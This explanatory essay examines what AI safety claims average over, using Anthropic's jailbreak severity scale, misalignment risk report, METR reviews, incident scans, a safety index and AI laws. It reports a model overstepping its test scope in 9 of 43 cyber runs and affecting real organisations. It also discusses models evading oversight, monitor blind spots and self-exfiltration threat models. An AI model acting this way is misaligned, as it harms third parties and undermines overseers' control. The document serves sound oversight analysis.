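In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes about the model's cyber safeguards: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." In the form of the template, this becomes:

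People looked for jailbreaks in Claude Opus 5.5 with its cyber safeguards on, and Anthropic rated the worst one they found below critical on a severity scale.

This is a worst case over the attacks people found, so it is only a lower bound on the worst case over all attacks. Its value depends on how many people searched, how skilled they were and how long they had, but the sentence omits all three.

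"Critical" presumably refers to a draft scale that Anthropic published when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. The scale scores a cyber jailbreak on four factors.

| Factor | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort |
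| Discoverability | Attackers can get hold of it more easily |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one before. Anthropic can raise the level at its discretion but not lower it.

Because the total is the sum of the factor scores, a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find gets no points for discoverability, however dangerous it is. That scoring makes sense for ordinary criminals, but a government's hackers may be able to spend months searching.

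The level also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A jailbreak of Opus 5.5 could therefore drop below critical just because a rival released a model with the same abilities.

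The claim is most relevant to the risk that a broad, easy jailbreak spreads soon after release. It leaves open whether anyone found a jailbreak one level down, and it doesn't cover harms outside cybersecurity. Anthropic has also temporarily widened the model's safety margin, blocking more harmless requests to catch more harmful ones.

### Best scores and reliability rates

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model "achieves the best scores of any model to date" on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The scores are probably averages over these scenarios, in which case the claim is that Opus 5.5 has the best average. That helps a customer choose between Claude models, but a model with the best average could still fail every time in some scenario.

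The system card also calls Opus 5.5's results on standard tests of harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. But in conversations with several messages, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. These changes can cancel out in an average over topics, but they affect different people, and someone whose stalker uses the model gains little from its better answers about weapons.

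OpenAI's claim of "over 95% reliability" in long, difficult conversations, mentioned earlier, is harder to put into the template:

> In long conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, more than 95% of GPT-5's [replies or conversations] met OpenAI's standard, on average over [users].

The first bracket determines how often a long conversation goes wrong. The second determines who is affected, because the same 5% could be spread evenly over all the users in the test or fall entirely on those with delusions. The claim is useful for checking whether safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, but it doesn't put an upper bound on harm to the worst-off group.

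### Two claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Roughly, a model is misaligned if something in its processing could influence its output and a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Two of the report's claims look similar but have different quantifiers:

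- Claim 2: "Expected harm from known misalignment is low"
- Claim 3: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely"

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the definitions. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of eight listed routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company. It is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

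Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and, for each, multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The table follows the breakdown in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
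| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 2 is about an average. Anthropic has seen misaligned behaviour in its models, so the probability of such behaviour is high, and the claim is that the expected catastrophic harm from it is small. A small expected harm is compatible with a small chance of something very bad.

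In Claim 3, "very unlikely" expresses Anthropic's confidence that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 don't have the problem. Testers can't measure this probability by counting failures, because a trained model either has the problem or doesn't, and every copy of it is the same. If Anthropic is wrong, the problem will affect a broad range of the models' work at once.

Nobody can tell from the two claims which risk is larger, because Claim 3 has no rating for harm. Suppose known misalignment is certain to exist and would cause 100 units of harm, of which safeguards prevent 90%. The risk is then 10 units. If pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% probability but would cause a million units of harm, of which safeguards prevent half, the risk is 500 units.

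The claims also need different evidence. A modest number of tests can reveal a problem that occurs over a broad range of inputs, unless the model hides it. Context-dependent misalignment resembles model A, which always fails on one query in a hundred, but it may affect a far smaller share of queries. Anthropic is therefore less confident about Claim 4 than about Claim 3.

Mowshowitz objects that the context in which a model is misaligned could be one where it is confident nobody is testing it, or where it has a lot to gain. Such a context would be rare in tests and common in real use. The objection is strong because whether misalignment counts as pervasive depends on the distribution of inputs, and the distribution that matters is the one at deployment.

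Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did, so those claims support the conclusion less than the same number of independent arguments would.

In the part of Claim 5 about reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, that many of the attempts would be monitored, and that the monitors would catch at least one. The argument fails if the monitors have a blind spot that covers every attempt. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, because the company didn't notice the open internet connection in its cybersecurity tests until it went looking.

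### METR's review of the argument

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

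The reviewers call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

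METR thus accepts Anthropic's conclusion for a different reason, which affects how long the conclusion will hold. An argument from limited capabilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. The system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". But that report covers models that existed by July 15. Opus 5.5 was trained differently, so the conclusion applies to it only if its capabilities and behaviour are similar enough to those of the earlier models. Anthropic ran new tests of both, and rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Claude Mythos 5.1 on AI research.

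METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access, covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Like the first, it agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but it considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

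### Nine runs in 43, or four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic published Claim 2 before reviewing an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

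The search of 141,006 test runs found three intrusions, and Anthropic later discovered a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It did not cover the AISI runs.

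| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Known incidents per transcript in the wide scan | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The second figure averages over a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no internet access and no reason to attack anything, so it gives almost no information about a cybersecurity test with an open connection. The first figure is a better guide to such a test, although its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 36%.

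The claim that there were "no others" also depends on the scan's accuracy. The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it is accurate, but a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. This scan could therefore miss half of all such incidents.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Composite scores average over more things than a single test does. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones. One of the evaluations tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used against them.

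The index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. It combines the two rates in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. If the mean is an ordinary weighted average, and refusals count for two thirds (an invented figure), these two models get the same score:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
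| G | 99% | 70% | 89.3 |
| H | 90% | 88% | 89.3 |

Model H gives ten times as many harmful answers as model G. A business whose users rarely ask for anything harmful might reasonably prefer model H, but it couldn't tell from a score of 89.3 alone that it had a choice to make.

Averaging over evaluations can hide a weakness in the same way. With equal weights, a model that scores 99 on four evaluations and 60 on the adversarial one averages 91.2, the same as a model that scores 91.2 on all five. Attackers would do much better against the first model, so a buyer worried about them should look at the adversarial evaluation by itself. Artificial Analysis also publishes refusal rates separately, which helps with the first problem.

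Artificial Analysis chooses the environments for its index more carefully than many testers do. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers because a motivated attacker could do the same.

For now the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. A high score is therefore no evidence of whether a chatbot slowly makes a lonely user more dependent on it.

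### How the law sets the quantifier

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information.

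An earlier draft had a higher threshold but counted harm more broadly. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The table assumes that a model contributed in one of the ways each version lists.

| Deaths or serious injuries | Earlier draft | Final law |
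|---|---|---|
| 60 people in one incident | Below the threshold | Above |
| 10 people in each of 12 attacks by one group | Above | Below, unless the attacks count as one incident |
| One person in each of 1,000 unrelated incidents | Below | Below |

The last row has by far the most victims. SB 53 adds up harm within an incident but not across incidents, so it suits the risk of a sudden disaster and leaves out harm that reaches people one at a time. Other laws may cover that harm, but a developer's SB 53 framework doesn't have to. The law also doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk has to be, so two developers could use the same threshold for harm and very different ones for probability.

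The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by the reach of the most capable general-purpose models and their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It specifies no equivalent number of deaths, and many small harms can qualify if they spread widely enough. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents without undue delay (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*).

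The EU's voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most likely to consist of many small harms. Developers who follow the code define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so much of the choice of quantifier is theirs. The EU's approach can cover more kinds of harm than California's, but it is harder to apply consistently and makes developers' claims harder to compare.

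### Defending each quantifier in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It divides one overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Anthropic's report has this structure. The blog post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* describes a 2025 predecessor as "something like a safety case".

Suppose a shop wants an agent to issue a million refunds a year, with at most a 1% chance that it ever pays out more than $10,000 by mistake. That allows about one such mistake per 100 million refunds. To show this by testing alone, the shop would need about 300 million refunds without such a mistake, so it needs a different argument for this claim than for the others.

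| Quantifier | Claim | Support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every episode | No refund exceeds $10,000 | A separate program rejects larger payments | A way to pay without that program |
| On average over requests | Fewer than 0.1% of refunds are wrong | No errors in 3,000 randomly chosen past requests | New products or different customers |
| For most expert attackers with a week to try | They can't redirect a refund | 20 independent experts tried and failed | A better attack becomes public |
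| In every environment where the agent runs | It can use only two approved tools | Access controls, with regular checks | Someone connects a third tool |
| For one training run | All of the above holds for this model | Every test used the released version | An update to the model |

If the claims are written separately, a reviewer can see which ones an update or a new tool affects, so the shop doesn't have to start again each time.

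It is easy to assume that a claim holds in every environment and forget having assumed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Their test results, however good, did not apply to these chats. A written claim that the classifiers cover all traffic would have given reviewers something specific to check.

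A developer also has to decide which models the case covers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model when it goes public. A periodic assessment can include models that only the company's staff use, such as Model 2. Its drawback is that new models appear between assessments, as Opus 5.5 illustrates.

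### Why developers report averages

A developer can estimate an average from a few thousand outputs, but finding the worst request or attack can take millions of outputs or weeks of expert work. Even searching for past incidents can take a lot of work. Anthropic explains that it used a quicker method for its first search partly because of the number of transcripts and partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. That method missed the fourth incident.

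Averages on a fixed test are also easier to compare than worst cases. Artificial Analysis can run the same requests on dozens of models, but the worst attack found on each model depends on who searched for attacks and for how long. Anthropic's severity scale is meant to make individual jailbreaks comparable too, so that companies and governments can discuss them in consistent terms.

Publishing the worst case in detail can help attackers. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted some text because publishing it could increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was commercially sensitive.

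The first of these is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but not to withhold how many people searched for one, how many hours they spent or what share of them succeeded. A developer can publish those figures without revealing how any attack works. Withholding examples also has a drawback, since the ones METR saw lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, and readers of the public report could not make the same correction.
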